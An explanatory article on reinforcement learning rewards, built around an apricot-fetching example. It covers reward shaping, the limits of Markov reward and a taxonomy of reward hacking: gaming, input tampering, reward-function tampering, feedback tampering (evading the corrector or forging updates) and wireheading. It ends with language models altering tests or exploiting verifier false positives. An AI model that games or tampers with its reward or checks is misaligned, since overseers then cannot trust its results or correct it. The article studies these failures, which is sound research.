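# Rewarding artificial agents for achieving goals: when the goal and the reward come apart

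## A goal achieved and a reward assigned

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, meaning a program or a robot that runs one, learns by trial and error without being shown the right action. After the agent acts, it receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts it comes to favour the actions that brought more reward. Designers use the method when they know what they want done but cannot easily specify how. The simplest version is a success reward, which the agent gets when it reaches the goal. When it misses, it gets nothing or a penalty. This works only to the extent that the reward matches whether the agent achieved the goal.

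Arbital is a reference website about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Its article *Environmental goals* gives the example of a designer who wants an agent to put one apricot on a plate. The agent gets a video feed of the room. A person watches the plate and presses a button when they see an apricot there, and each press sends the agent a reward. As long as the person presses the button exactly when there is an apricot on the plate, learning to turn the reward from 0 to 1 is equivalent to learning to put an apricot on the plate.

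Still, three separate events are involved: an apricot ends up on the plate, which achieves the goal; the person looks and judges that the goal is achieved; and a signal travels down a wire to give the agent a number. Normally each event causes the next, but none of them guarantees it. If the person has left the room, they won't press the button even for a real apricot. A fake apricot may persuade them to press it, and an agent that gets control of the button or its wiring can collect its reward of 1 while the plate is empty and the person is asleep. According to Arbital, the designer had in mind only one effective route from the agent's actions to the reward, through a real apricot, but a sufficiently capable agent would have others.

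The same events occur when a company trains a language model to write software. The model's code fixes the bug or doesn't, a test suite passes or fails it, and a score goes back into training. Whatever does the scoring is the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses the term for a reward model (a second model that scores outputs) during training, an evaluation grader during testing, or a monitor once the model is in use.

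### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most of the terms come from the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which sets them out in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The agent is whatever learns and makes decisions, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. In the apricot room, the state covers where the fruit is, where the robot's arm is and whether the person is looking, and an action might be a small movement of the arm. In the theory, the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. A decision problem with that property is called a Markov decision process, or MDP, and nearly all the formal work on reward starts from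 one.

An agent's policy gives the probability that it will take each action in each state. Training changes the policy. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action together. Sutton and Barto describe an office robot that collects empty cans. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. These two numbers strongly influence how cautious the robot should be.

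The agent's task is to get as much reward as it can over the long run, and the return is the quantity that makes this exact. It adds up all future rewards, usually with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that shrinks the later ones:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step from now adds 0.81 to the return. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, later rewards count for more. A value function gives, for each state, the return the agent can expect from there under a given policy. A state can have a high value without bringing an immediate reward. Holding an apricot just above the plate earns nothing because the person has not pressed yet, but it has a high value because a press will very likely follow.

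All of this rests on what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. The hypothesis identifies the agent's purpose with receiving the number, the last event in the apricot room, and leaves it to the designer to make sure that the apricot comes with it. Sutton and Barto insist in their textbook that rewards must truly indicate what the designer wants. They advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, since a program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them and lose the game.

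That advice concerns which rule to write down. Whether the reward will follow the rule is a separate question, which Sutton and Barto settle in their textbook by where they draw the boundary of the agent. They count the computation of reward as part of the environment, even when the circuits are inside the robot's own body. They reason that this computation defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. This is a sensible convention for setting up a problem, but it doesn't physically secure a reward button on a table, which is part of the environment that the agent's actions can affect.

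Learning from reward is different from planning with a reward function. An agent that learns from reward does not need to know what reward is or where it comes from. After the agent acts, it receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts its policy or value estimates so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

A planning agent uses a model of its environment to imagine the results of possible courses of action before taking any of them. It scores each imagined future and chooses the one with the best score, so its choice depends heavily on how it scores them. Suppose the agent considers taping the reward button down. If it scores futures by predicting the reward signal it will receive, taping the button gets the highest score. If it instead applies a reward function that amounts to "apricot on the plate" to the imagined room, taping the button scores zero because the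 imagined plate is empty. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) traces a design of the second kind to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed in 2007 that an agent judge simulated futures by the reward function it has when it is planning. Such an agent still needs a way to get the right reward function.

### Intended and observed reward

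Everitt and colleagues also supply a compact notation for the difference between what an agent is paid and what its designer would want to pay it:

$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad R^*_t = R(S_t; \Theta^*)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state at time $t$, and Θ stands for a set of parameters that determine what the reward function rewards. The reward has the same time index as the state it is given for. Sutton and Barto index it one step later, and both conventions are common. $\Theta_t$ describes the reward function in force at time $t$, and $\Theta^*$ describes the one the designer intends. So $R_t$ is the observed reward, which the agent actually receives, and $R^*_t$ is the intended reward, which it would receive if rewards always matched what the designer wants. Only $\Theta_t$ has a time index, because the function in force can change when a user updates it or the agent interferes with it,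 while the designer's intention stays fixed.

In the apricot room, the intended reward is 1 when a real apricot lies on the plate and 0 otherwise, but the rule in force gives 1 when the person sees something that looks like an apricot. If the person sees a wax apricot on the plate, $R_t$ is 1 and $R^*_t$ is 0. If a real apricot is there but the person is looking at a phone, $R_t$ is 0 and $R^*_t$ is 1. The gap is any case where the two differ, in either direction and from any cause. Here $\Theta_t$ covers the whole reward process, including the person and the wire. Everitt and colleagues mostly reserve it for the implemented reward function, the program or model that turns information about the world into a number, and they treat corrupted information in a separate model.

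Other papers make the same distinction in different notation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a function $r^*$ for the designer's preferences and a proxy $\hat{r}$ that the agent optimises, and attributes the difference to the difficulty of specifying complex preferences exactly. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues group such specification errors with broken sensors and hijacked reward channels. Their "corruption function" maps the true reward in each state to the reward the agent observes there.

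The gap is systematic rather than random. Most reinforcement learning methods cope with a noisy reward, because if the person's finger slips now and then, on good and bad attempts alike, the errors average out over many trials. Everitt and colleagues (2017) considered observed reward that is wrong on average in particular states, by any amount up to the full range of the scale. The person rewards a convincing wax apricot every time, so more practice only strengthens the agent's association between wax and reward.

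We also can't learn much about the agent from a gap of zero between the observed and intended rewards. If the agent leans on the button while a real apricot happens to be on the plate, the two rewards are equal, just as they would be if it had fetched the apricot and left the button alone.

Measuring the gap between the true reward and the reward an agent observes requires knowing both, which people rarely do outside a simulation. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *REALab* that reward usually serves both to evaluate how well the agent performed the task and to give the agent feedback to learn from. Standard theory uses one number for both purposes, assuming that the observed reward always matches the true one. This assumption holds in an ordinary simulator because the program that runs the simulated world also computes the score and passes it to the agent through a channel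 that no action can affect.

Kumar and colleagues built a simulator without that channel. In their three-dimensional room, the current reward is stored as the distance between two blocks, so an agent that can push objects can change the stored reward by pushing the blocks. The researchers can still read the true reward from the simulator's internal state, which a real kitchen doesn't have, and measure exactly how far the stored reward differs from it.

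### Why the gap cannot be defined away

If the goal is defined as whatever earns reward, achieving the goal and earning reward always coincide, but the definition leaves out what the designer wanted. Suppose the designer wanted an apricot. An agent that earns reward by delivering a wax apricot, or by taping down the reward button, counts as successful even though the designer gets no fruit.

The opposite approach is to specify that the agent is rewarded if and only if there really is an apricot. That describes $R^*_t$ correctly but does not deliver the reward. Somebody or something has to detect the apricot, using eyes, a camera, scales or another instrument that responds to apricots and sometimes to other things. Taylor and colleagues (2016) consider a system that should put food in a room, trained with a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when food is there. An object of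 the right weight that looked like a sandwich from both the camera's angle and the person's would produce the same readings, button press and reward as a sandwich. The training data therefore fit the goal of putting food in the room, but also fit other goals.

More and better sensors help, and a decent scale may be enough for an agent of modest abilities. But each new sensor is another part of the reward process that can be fooled in its own way, and Taylor and colleagues think that relying on ever more elaborate sensors is unlikely to keep up with highly capable systems. The person with the button is in much the same position as the camera, because they also observe the goal only indirectly. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on directing an AI system at human values, treats what people want in general as a function of latent variables, which are things that figure in their model of the world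 but that they never observe directly. For example, a person who wants the apricot sees light coming off something orange.

A more promising idea is to define the goal in terms of the agent's model of the world instead of its camera feed. *Stable Pointers to Value II* examines this using the example of building bridges. The agent first learns a model of its surroundings by trying to predict them. Separately, it learns from examples which situations in that model count as building a bridge. If it then considers a new trick, such as playing a video of a bridge in front of its camera, it might well reject the plan for the right reason, which is that no bridge gets built.

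The examples, however, still need labels, and the labels come from people. So the hypothesis "success means the situations that people recorded and labelled as bridge-building" will always fit the training data at least as well as the hypothesis "success means building a bridge", and it will fit better if a labeller ever made a mistake. More counterexamples cannot rule out the first hypothesis, because that would take a case that people labelled as both a success and a failure. This argument shows that the data leave the question open, but it doesn't settle which hypothesis a particular learner would adopt. A learner that favours simple concepts might easily learn that success means building a bridge.

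In each of these attempts, the agent gets information about the goal only through a physical process. That process can be wrong, and it is part of the world the agent acts in. In their 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues formalized this difficulty and proved that an agent cannot work out the true reward from the observed one without some assumption about how the two are related.

This leaves two questions about any agent that learns from success rewards. The first, stability, is whether the reward gives the agent an understanding of the goal that persists when its circumstances or abilities change. For example, an agent with a stable goal that was trained in a room where only real apricots earned a reward would keep fetching real apricots after it learned to make wax ones. The second, manipulation, is under what conditions an agent will protect the reward signal, fake the evidence behind it,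 or rewrite the process that produces it.

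## What a reward for success tells an agent to do

People who describe a reward that jumps on success and falls on failure may mean a score given at the end of an attempt, a change in some measure of progress, or a prediction error, which is the difference between how well things turned out and how well the agent expected them to. Only the score defines the goal. The other two help an agent learn, and either can fall even if the designer has penalised nothing.

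### Payment, progress and prediction error

The agent is rewarded only after someone has judged the attempt. It receives +1 if there is an apricot on the plate, 0 or −1 if there isn't, and 0 on every step before that. This gives an untrained agent very little information about how to improve. If it starts by moving its arm at random, it could make thousands of attempts without getting any fruit onto the plate, and all of them would receive the same reward.

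Designers therefore often add small rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping, which can easily go wrong. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 for every move and earns 100 for reaching its goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward and a move back then earn −1 + 3 − 1 = +1 in total, and the bicycle can repeat the pair forever. Without discounting, the total eventually exceeds the single reward of 100. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not punish it for cycling away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

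The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state a number Φ, its potential, which is higher the more promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is the change in potential:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the potential rises by 3 with each move towards the goal, moving back loses the 3 gained by moving forward, so the round trip still totals −2, as it did before the designer added anything. Along any path, the extra rewards cancel except for the potentials at the start and end. If the end always has potential 0, the agent's expected return from a state s changes by −Φ(s) whatever it does next, so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change except rescaling the rewards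 can make a worse policy look best. Rewards for reducing an internal drive such as hunger are also differences in potential.

The prediction error, written δ, is something the learning algorithm computes for itself:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received and $V$ is the agent's current estimate of the expected return from a state. Suppose a practiced agent is one step away from the verdict and expects to succeed nine times out of ten, so $V(s)$ is 0.9. After the verdict the attempt is over and $V(s')$ is 0. If the agent succeeds, δ is 1 − 0.9 = +0.1. If it misses, δ is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, a large negative error even though the reward is only ever 1 or 0. Over ten typical attempts, nine errors of +0.1 cancel one of −0.9, so the estimate has no net change. For a beginner with an estimate of 0, the same two rewards produce errors of +1 and 0.

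The error δ can also be nonzero when the agent receives no reward. If the agent finds the fruit bowl empty and its estimate drops from 0.9 to 0.2, δ is immediately about −0.7. So δ, which neuroscientists often compare to dopamine activity in the brain, depends on the agent's expectations as well as on the goal.

Progress rewards are closely related to prediction error. If the designer uses the value function $V$ as the potential, the original reward plus the shaping reward is $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which is the prediction error δ. Klassen points out that if the potential Φ is the value of each state under the best policy, the best return still available from every state becomes 0. Any shortfall then shows up immediately, which makes learning easy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates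 as a learner without them whose initial value estimates already include the potential. A well-made progress reward therefore works like a hint about where the original rewards are, without changing the goal.

### Two routes to one apricot

Because the reward defines the goal, its size and timing affect what the agent does. Suppose the agent can fetch an apricot by two routes. Route A takes 5 steps and succeeds with probability 0.8. Route B takes 10 steps and succeeds with probability 0.9. The reward comes one step after the last move, so the return discounts it by a factor of $\gamma^5$ on route A and $\gamma^{10}$ on route B. With a reward of +1 for success, 0 for failure and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.95, route A is worth 0.8 × 0.95⁵ = 0.619 and route B is worth 0.9 × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.539. An agent that maximises expected return takes route A.

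| Payment | Discount factor | Route A | Route B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for success, 0 for a miss | 0.95 | 0.619 | 0.539 | A |
| +1 for success, −1 for a miss | 0.95 | 0.464 | 0.479 | B |
| +1 for success, 0 for a miss | 0.99 | 0.761 | 0.814 | B |
| +1 for success, −1 for a miss | 0.99 | 0.571 | 0.724 | B |

With a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 1 for a miss switches the agent's choice from route A to route B. Route B has half as many misses, and they come later, so the penalty lowers the value of route A by 0.155 and that of route B by only 0.060. Any penalty above about 0.845 is enough to cause the switch. With no penalty, the agent also switches to route B if the discount factor rises above about 0.977.

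Changing the rewards for success and failure from 1 and 0 to 1 and −1 can change the agent's choice. In ordinary decision theory, doubling every payoff and subtracting 1 changes no choices, but here the subtraction would have to apply to every step, and the intermediate steps still give 0. Without discounting, route B would be better under both reward schemes. With discounting, a penalty can even encourage stalling. An agent whose chance of success is only 0.3 on either route expects a final reward of −0.4, which has a discounted value of −0.310 after 5 steps and −0.239 after 10, so it does better by taking longer.

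The instruction "put an apricot on the plate" doesn't specify whether raising the chance of success by ten percentage points is worth five more steps. A designer who sets the rewards to +1 and −1 and the discount factor to 0.95 has decided this, possibly without noticing.

### Tasks that no reward can express

In the apricot room, a designer can produce either preference by choosing suitable numbers. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that such numbers exist for every goal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested this by separating what a task is from how a designer conveys it to an agent. They define one kind of task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses such a task if all the acceptable policies have the same expected return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. They considered only Markov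 reward functions, which depend on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier.

They proved that in some environments there are tasks that no such reward function can express. In one example, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, but it can be any direction. All four directions are acceptable, so on any given square all four moves must be equally good. But the reward for each move depends only on the square and the move, so a zigzag path is then equally good too. In another example, two policies differ only in what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Both policies earn the same under every reward function, so no reward can make one acceptable and the other not.

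*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a simple test for whether some reward makes a given set of policies exactly the best ones. There must be a list of permitted actions for each state such that the set contains every policy that follows the lists and no others. The designer can then give a reward of 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other. A task such as "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" fails the test, because a reward that makes this policy optimal must make all three moves equally good, and playing rock every time is then optimal too.

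Such exceptions also arose when Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, using 200 sets for each data point. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward function that expressed them, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none.

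In one of their experiments, an agent on a small grid earned a standard success reward of +1 for reaching a flag and −1 for entering a fire. Each time it tried to move, it slipped sideways with probability 0.35. The researchers wanted it to follow one of two very cautious policies that never risk a slip into the fire. The agent soon learned one of them when given a reward designed for those policies, but with the standard reward it settled on behaviour slightly different from both. The standard reward was for reaching the flag and avoiding the fire, which was not quite the same task as reaching the flag while staying well clear of the fire.

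They also found that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments even though no single function works in both. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will be in may therefore have no correct reward function to write, even when the task is clear.

Some of these limits have workarounds. If the state records the agent's previous move, a reward that penalises changes of direction is Markov again. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) replaced the single number with several and proved that this is enough to express every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. Both remedies complicate the reward signal and require someone to supply the extra information.

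### Five conditions on a goal

Abel and colleagues found tasks that reward cannot express. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which goals reward can express. The paper treats a goal as a preference between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories, since an agent can rarely be sure what its actions will lead to. A Markov reward can represent this preference if and only if the preference meets five conditions, the first four of which come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

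Completeness requires a judgement about every pair of options. It allows a person to like an apple and a banana equally, but not to decline to compare them. In the apricot room, the designer has to compare 0.8 in five steps with 0.9 in ten, and the reward scheme settles the comparison if the designer has no view. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object that some values, such as happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast, may not be comparable at all. A designer who writes a reward function still has to put them on one scale.

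Transitivity rules out cycles. Someone who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate must prefer apples to chocolate.

Independence concerns lotteries that share an outcome. Suppose two lotteries use coins with the same chance of heads. The first gives an apple on heads, the second gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas must prefer the first lottery, however unlikely heads is. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a limit can break this condition. Imagine a robot that should fetch as much fruit as possible while breaking no more than 0.1 plates on average. If it works carefully, it fetches one apricot and breaks nothing. If it works fast, it fetches three and breaks 0.2 plates on average, so the designer prefers careful work. Now suppose the robot works only if a fair coin lands heads. Fast work then breaks only 0.1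 plates on average, which is within the limit, and still brings more fruit than careful work, so the designer prefers fast work.

Continuity requires that if someone prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, there must be odds at which a gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good to them as a banana for certain. A rule never to risk a life for fruit, at any odds, violates continuity because it has no such break-even point.

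*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* introduces the fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. If the same step is added before two histories, the preference between them may shrink by a factor γ, which can depend on the step, but it may not reverse. When γ is 1, the preference stays equally strong. In that case, if a coin decides between a good day and a bad day, and one of them must begin with an hour's wait, a person who meets the condition doesn't care which. The task of always moving in the same direction violates the condition, because the designer prefers left to up after a step left, but up to left after a step up.

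When all five conditions hold, there is a utility function $u$ such that, for any step $t$ followed by a history $h$,

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

This is a slightly more general form of the return, in which the discount can vary from step to step. The preference determines the discount, so changing it from 0.95 to 0.99 in the apricot room changed the goal. If only the first four conditions hold, a reward still exists, but it may depend on the entire history. The reward for a new step is then the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history.

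Attitudes to risk are another case. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. If the designer cares enough about a steady total, the agent should choose the opposite of what it first received. A policy that depends only on the present state cannot do this, so no Markov reward will produce this behavior unless the state includes the earlier result.

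A plain success reward may still work for a goal like putting an apricot on a plate. The difficulties come from the qualifications that people ordinarily attach to goals, such as staying within a limit, being consistent or never taking a certain kind of risk.

### Reward as a notation

A reward of 7 means nothing on its own. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare reward to a language in which rewards are the symbols, the rules for discounting and adding them are the grammar, and the meaning is a preference over ways of behaving. Two reward functions mean the same if they rank behaviour in the same way, just as two differently worded sentences can describe the same event.

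Potential-based shaping changes the reward without changing which policies are best. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish the Boston Marathon in under four hours and stays motivated by trying each day to beat the previous day's time. This works only if the runner is also averse to getting slower. Otherwise the best plan is to slow down and improve again repeatedly, like the bicycle that goes back and forth. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result of Ng and colleagues to all reward changes that preserve the best policies.

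This account defines a reward's meaning by what a perfect maximiser would do in a given environment. It is useful because it separates rewards that a designer might describe in the same way, as rewards for fetching an apricot. At a discount factor of 0.95, for example, +1 for success alone means something different from +1 for success with a penalty of 1 for a miss. But the account leaves open what a trained agent has learned, and the meaning it assigns depends on the environment. In a room that contains only real apricots, "reward apricots" and "reward things that look like apricots" mean the same because they rank every available policy identically. If someone brings in a wax apricot, their meanings differ because only the second rewards fetching it.

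Bowling and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining preferences over histories without mentioning any particular environment. However, their histories consist of either the agent's or the designer's observations. If a wax apricot and a real one look the same to the designer throughout, they produce the same history, so no preference over these histories can rank one above the other.

### Goals with a test attached

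Classical planning, an older branch of AI, defines a goal differently, as a condition that a state either meets or doesn't. "An apricot is on the plate" is true or false of the room. Details irrelevant to the condition make no difference to whether it is met. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (2022) gives the example of an agent that wants to reach the garden, which it can do whatever the colour of the sky. Unlike a reward scheme, the condition alone also provides no basis for choosing between routes A and B, since both end with an apricot on the plate when they succeed.

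Some reinforcement learning agents combine a condition with a reward. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, survey agents that set their own goals, which they call autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". They define a goal as a pair:

$$g = (z_g, R_g)$$

Here $z_g$ is a compact description of the goal, such as a set of coordinates, an image or a sentence, and $R_g$ is a goal-achievement function that measures progress towards the goal. For a target position, the function might return 1 when the distance between the current state and the target is below some threshold, and 0 otherwise. For a goal such as "grow any blue object", it might be a trained classifier that classifies states by whether they fit the sentence. The agent picks a goal, acts on it and computes its own reward.

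Sutton and Barto keep the computation of reward outside the agent, but *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) makes explicit that an autotelic agent has the reward function inside it. The agent can therefore learn from a failed attempt by scoring it against a different goal, which it couldn't do if it only received a 0 from outside. For example, if it drops the apricot on the floor instead of putting it on the plate, it can score the attempt as a success at putting an apricot on the floor and learn from that.

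A goal-achievement function also gives the agent a test for success that it can apply to situations nobody has rewarded, which a reward alone does not. But the test works on the agent's representation of the state. If that representation places a wax apricot and a real one at almost the same point, both fall within the threshold for success, and the agent gives itself a reward of 1 for either.

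## Ways a reward can be paid without the goal being met

An agent rewarded for finding apricots can earn the reward with a wax one, whether a person, a program or the agent's own test does the judging. It could also tape a photograph of an apricot over the camera, rewrite the program that recognises apricots, or take control of the wire that carries the reward signal. Researchers have names for these routes, though they disagree about some of the distinctions. The names are useful because a remedy for one route often does nothing against another.

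Reward hacking is the umbrella term for getting reward in ways the designer did not intend. A solution can be surprising without being reward hacking. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) contrasts a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which no human would have recommended, with an agent that exploits a bug in a simulator. Designers want more moves like AlphaGo's and no such exploits, but a rising reward could come from either.

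### Tracing a payment back

In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues use a model in which the reward function never receives the state of the world itself, only an observation of it. In its simplest form:

$$O_t = O(S_t;\Theta^O_t) \qquad\qquad R_t = R(O_t;\Theta^R_t)$$

Here $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the situation in the room turns into sensor readings, and $\Theta^R_t$ is again the current reward function. To classify a reward given without the goal being met, we find where the process first went wrong.

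In reward gaming, an agent exploits a flaw in what the reward function rewards, without changing the reward process the designer built. For example, if a program gives a reward of 1 each time an apricot arrives on the plate, the agent can collect rewards by repeatedly picking up the same apricot and putting it back. Every sensor reading is accurate. If the original reward function would still give the reward when provided with a complete and truthful account of what happened, the flaw is in the function and the agent is gaming it.

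If accurate readings would have prevented the reward, the fault lies in the readings. In input tampering, the agent changes how the readings relate to the facts that matter for the task, beyond the variation the designer allowed for. If the reward function uses the robot's own camera, the picture changes harmlessly whenever the robot turns its head, but taping a photograph of an apricot to the lens is tampering. Everitt and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, which makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

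In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the reward function, for example by editing the apricot program so that it returns 1 for an empty plate. The test is to restore the function that the designer's own work would have produced and see whether the reward disappears. The test refers to the designer's own work because users also change reward functions, and a user's correction isn't tampering. Everitt and colleagues therefore define this kind of tampering as influencing the reward function by breaking one of the conditions under which the user expects it to match the intention.

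Feedback tampering is a form of reward-function tampering that can arise when the reward function learns from people. In Leike and colleagues' proposal, a user trains a reward model with feedback while the agent is learning from that model, so the agent's behaviour can affect the feedback. An agent might avoid the person who would have corrected a mistaken reward model, or send the model a forged update. The relevant comparison is with what the function would have learned if the agent had not interfered.

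Wireheading, in the narrow sense, happens at the last step, when the agent raises the signal directly and receives a higher number than the reward function computed. This would happen in the apricot room if the person judged the plate empty but the agent got a 1 because it was leaning on the button.

### The same behaviour under different names

Researchers draw these lines in different places. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses "reward hacking" for all of these cases. An office-cleaning robot might close its eyes if its reward depends on seeing no mess, or pour bleach down the drain if its reward depends on how much bleach it uses. The term also covers an agent that tampers with the sensor counting its score in a board game. Everitt and colleagues used "reward corruption" just as broadly in 2017. Their 2021 paper mostly separates reward tampering from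 gaming, but it also describes input tampering, in which false readings produce the wrong reward, as a kind of gaming.

The term "wireheading" varies most in meaning. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) use it for tampering with the inputs, the reward function or the reward signal. They conjecture that the only other way an agent's goals can conflict with its designer's is specification gaming, another name for reward gaming. In the online post *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, the word means only tampering with the reward signal.

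| What the agent exploits or changes | Amodei and colleagues | Everitt and colleagues, 2021 | Majha and colleagues | *Clarifying wireheading terminology* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in what the function pays for | Reward hacking | Gaming, outside reward tampering | Specification gaming | Specification gaming or reward hacking |
| The readings | Reward hacking | Input tampering | Wireheading | Input tampering |
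| The reward function | Reward hacking | Reward-function tampering | Wireheading | Reward-function tampering |
| The number after the function computes it | Reward hacking | Reward-function tampering, "sometimes called wireheading" | Wireheading | Wireheading |

These distinctions may not matter to an agent that only maximises reward. Majha and colleagues built small grid worlds with a special blue tile. In one version, stepping on the tile fixed the reward signal at its maximum. In others, it changed the reward function so that every state earned the maximum, replaced the agent's observations with rewarding ones, or altered the process that generated the observations. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently moved to the tile.

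The distinctions between these failures matter to the designer because they call for different fixes. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) points out that a misspecified reward calls for a better specification, whereas wireheading calls for a system in which the agent cannot control its reward signal. An agent that controls the signal can bypass even a perfect specification, and securing the signal does not stop a the agent from being rewarded for the wrong thing if the specification is flawed.

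*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) defines hackability by how two reward functions rank the same behaviour, regardless of the mechanism. For example, a designer might value a clean attic at 1 and a clean bedroom and kitchen at 2 together, while the cleaning robot's reward is 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. The reward then ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, but the designer's values rank it below. A reward is hackable if it ranks any two courses of action in the opposite order to the designer's values. This definition suits experiments because it needs only two scores, the reward and the true value.

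### Four hard cases

Researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and it found that it could collect a high reward by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. The score accurately reflected what the agent did, so this is a case of gaming the reward, although Everitt and colleagues counted it as reward corruption in 2017.

Their paper also imagines a house robot that discovers it gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its reward sensor or overflows a buffer in memory. How to classify this depends on which part of the system the water affects. A short circuit that feeds false readings to the reward function is input tampering, and an overflow that corrupts the running function is reward-function tampering. If the water affects only the channel between the function and the agent, this is wireheading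 in the narrow sense. If a pipe bursts over the robot while it is dusting, its reward is corrupt but the robot hasn't tampered with anything.

The learning algorithm treats each of these cases as a state of the world with a high reward. Everitt and colleagues noted in 2021 that reward-function tampering can't be identified from a standard Markov decision process alone. Someone must also specify which part of the world counts as the reward function and what the designer was relying on.

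The robot hand is a borderline case between gaming the reward function and tampering with its input. In 2017 OpenAI reported that a robot meant to grasp an object had learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that the people judging the video saw what looked like a grasp. Nobody had interfered with the camera, but accurate information about the hand would have stopped the reward, which suggests input tampering. Everitt and colleagues discuss the similar case of an agent that puts a picture in front of a camera, and they judge it by the features that matter for the task. By that standard the robot hand tampered with the input, because the image no longer showed whether the robot had grasped the object, even though it still matched the scene in front of the camera. Someone who takes the reward function to be "reward whatever looks like a grasp from this angle" could still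 call it gaming. The wax apricot is also a borderline case, and its classification depends on whether the person's eyesight counts as a sensor or as part of the rule.

The word wireheading goes back to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. They put electrodes into rats' brains and let the animals trigger the current themselves. Everitt and colleagues write that the rats quickly became addicted to pressing the button, "even forgetting to eat and sleep". Whether this counts as wireheading depends on which reward was intended, even though the stimulation skips food, taste and everything else that normally comes before a reward. The experimenters installed the electrodes, and each press delivered exactly what they had arranged. The rats count as wireheading only if the intended reward is the one their brains would have produced unaided, for things like eating. A rat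 has no designer who could have intended that, unless evolution counts as one.

### How a false positive becomes a training signal

The most common success reward today comes from an automatic check on a language model's output. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier compares the model's answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A model that alters the tests is tampering. If a wrong program passes unaltered tests, the result is a false positive, and a model that comes to rely on such passes is gaming the reward.

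Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, can reinforce wrong answers that a verifier accepts. The model writes several answers to one question. The algorithm scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation, then makes answers with positive scores more likely. Say the model writes eight answers and the verifier accepts four, of which two are right and two are wrong. If accepted answers get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the accepted answers score +1 and the others score −1. Training then makes the two accepted wrong answers more likely, just as it does the two right ones. If the verifier accepts only wrong answers, training reinforces only those. If it accepts all eight answers, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the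 question.

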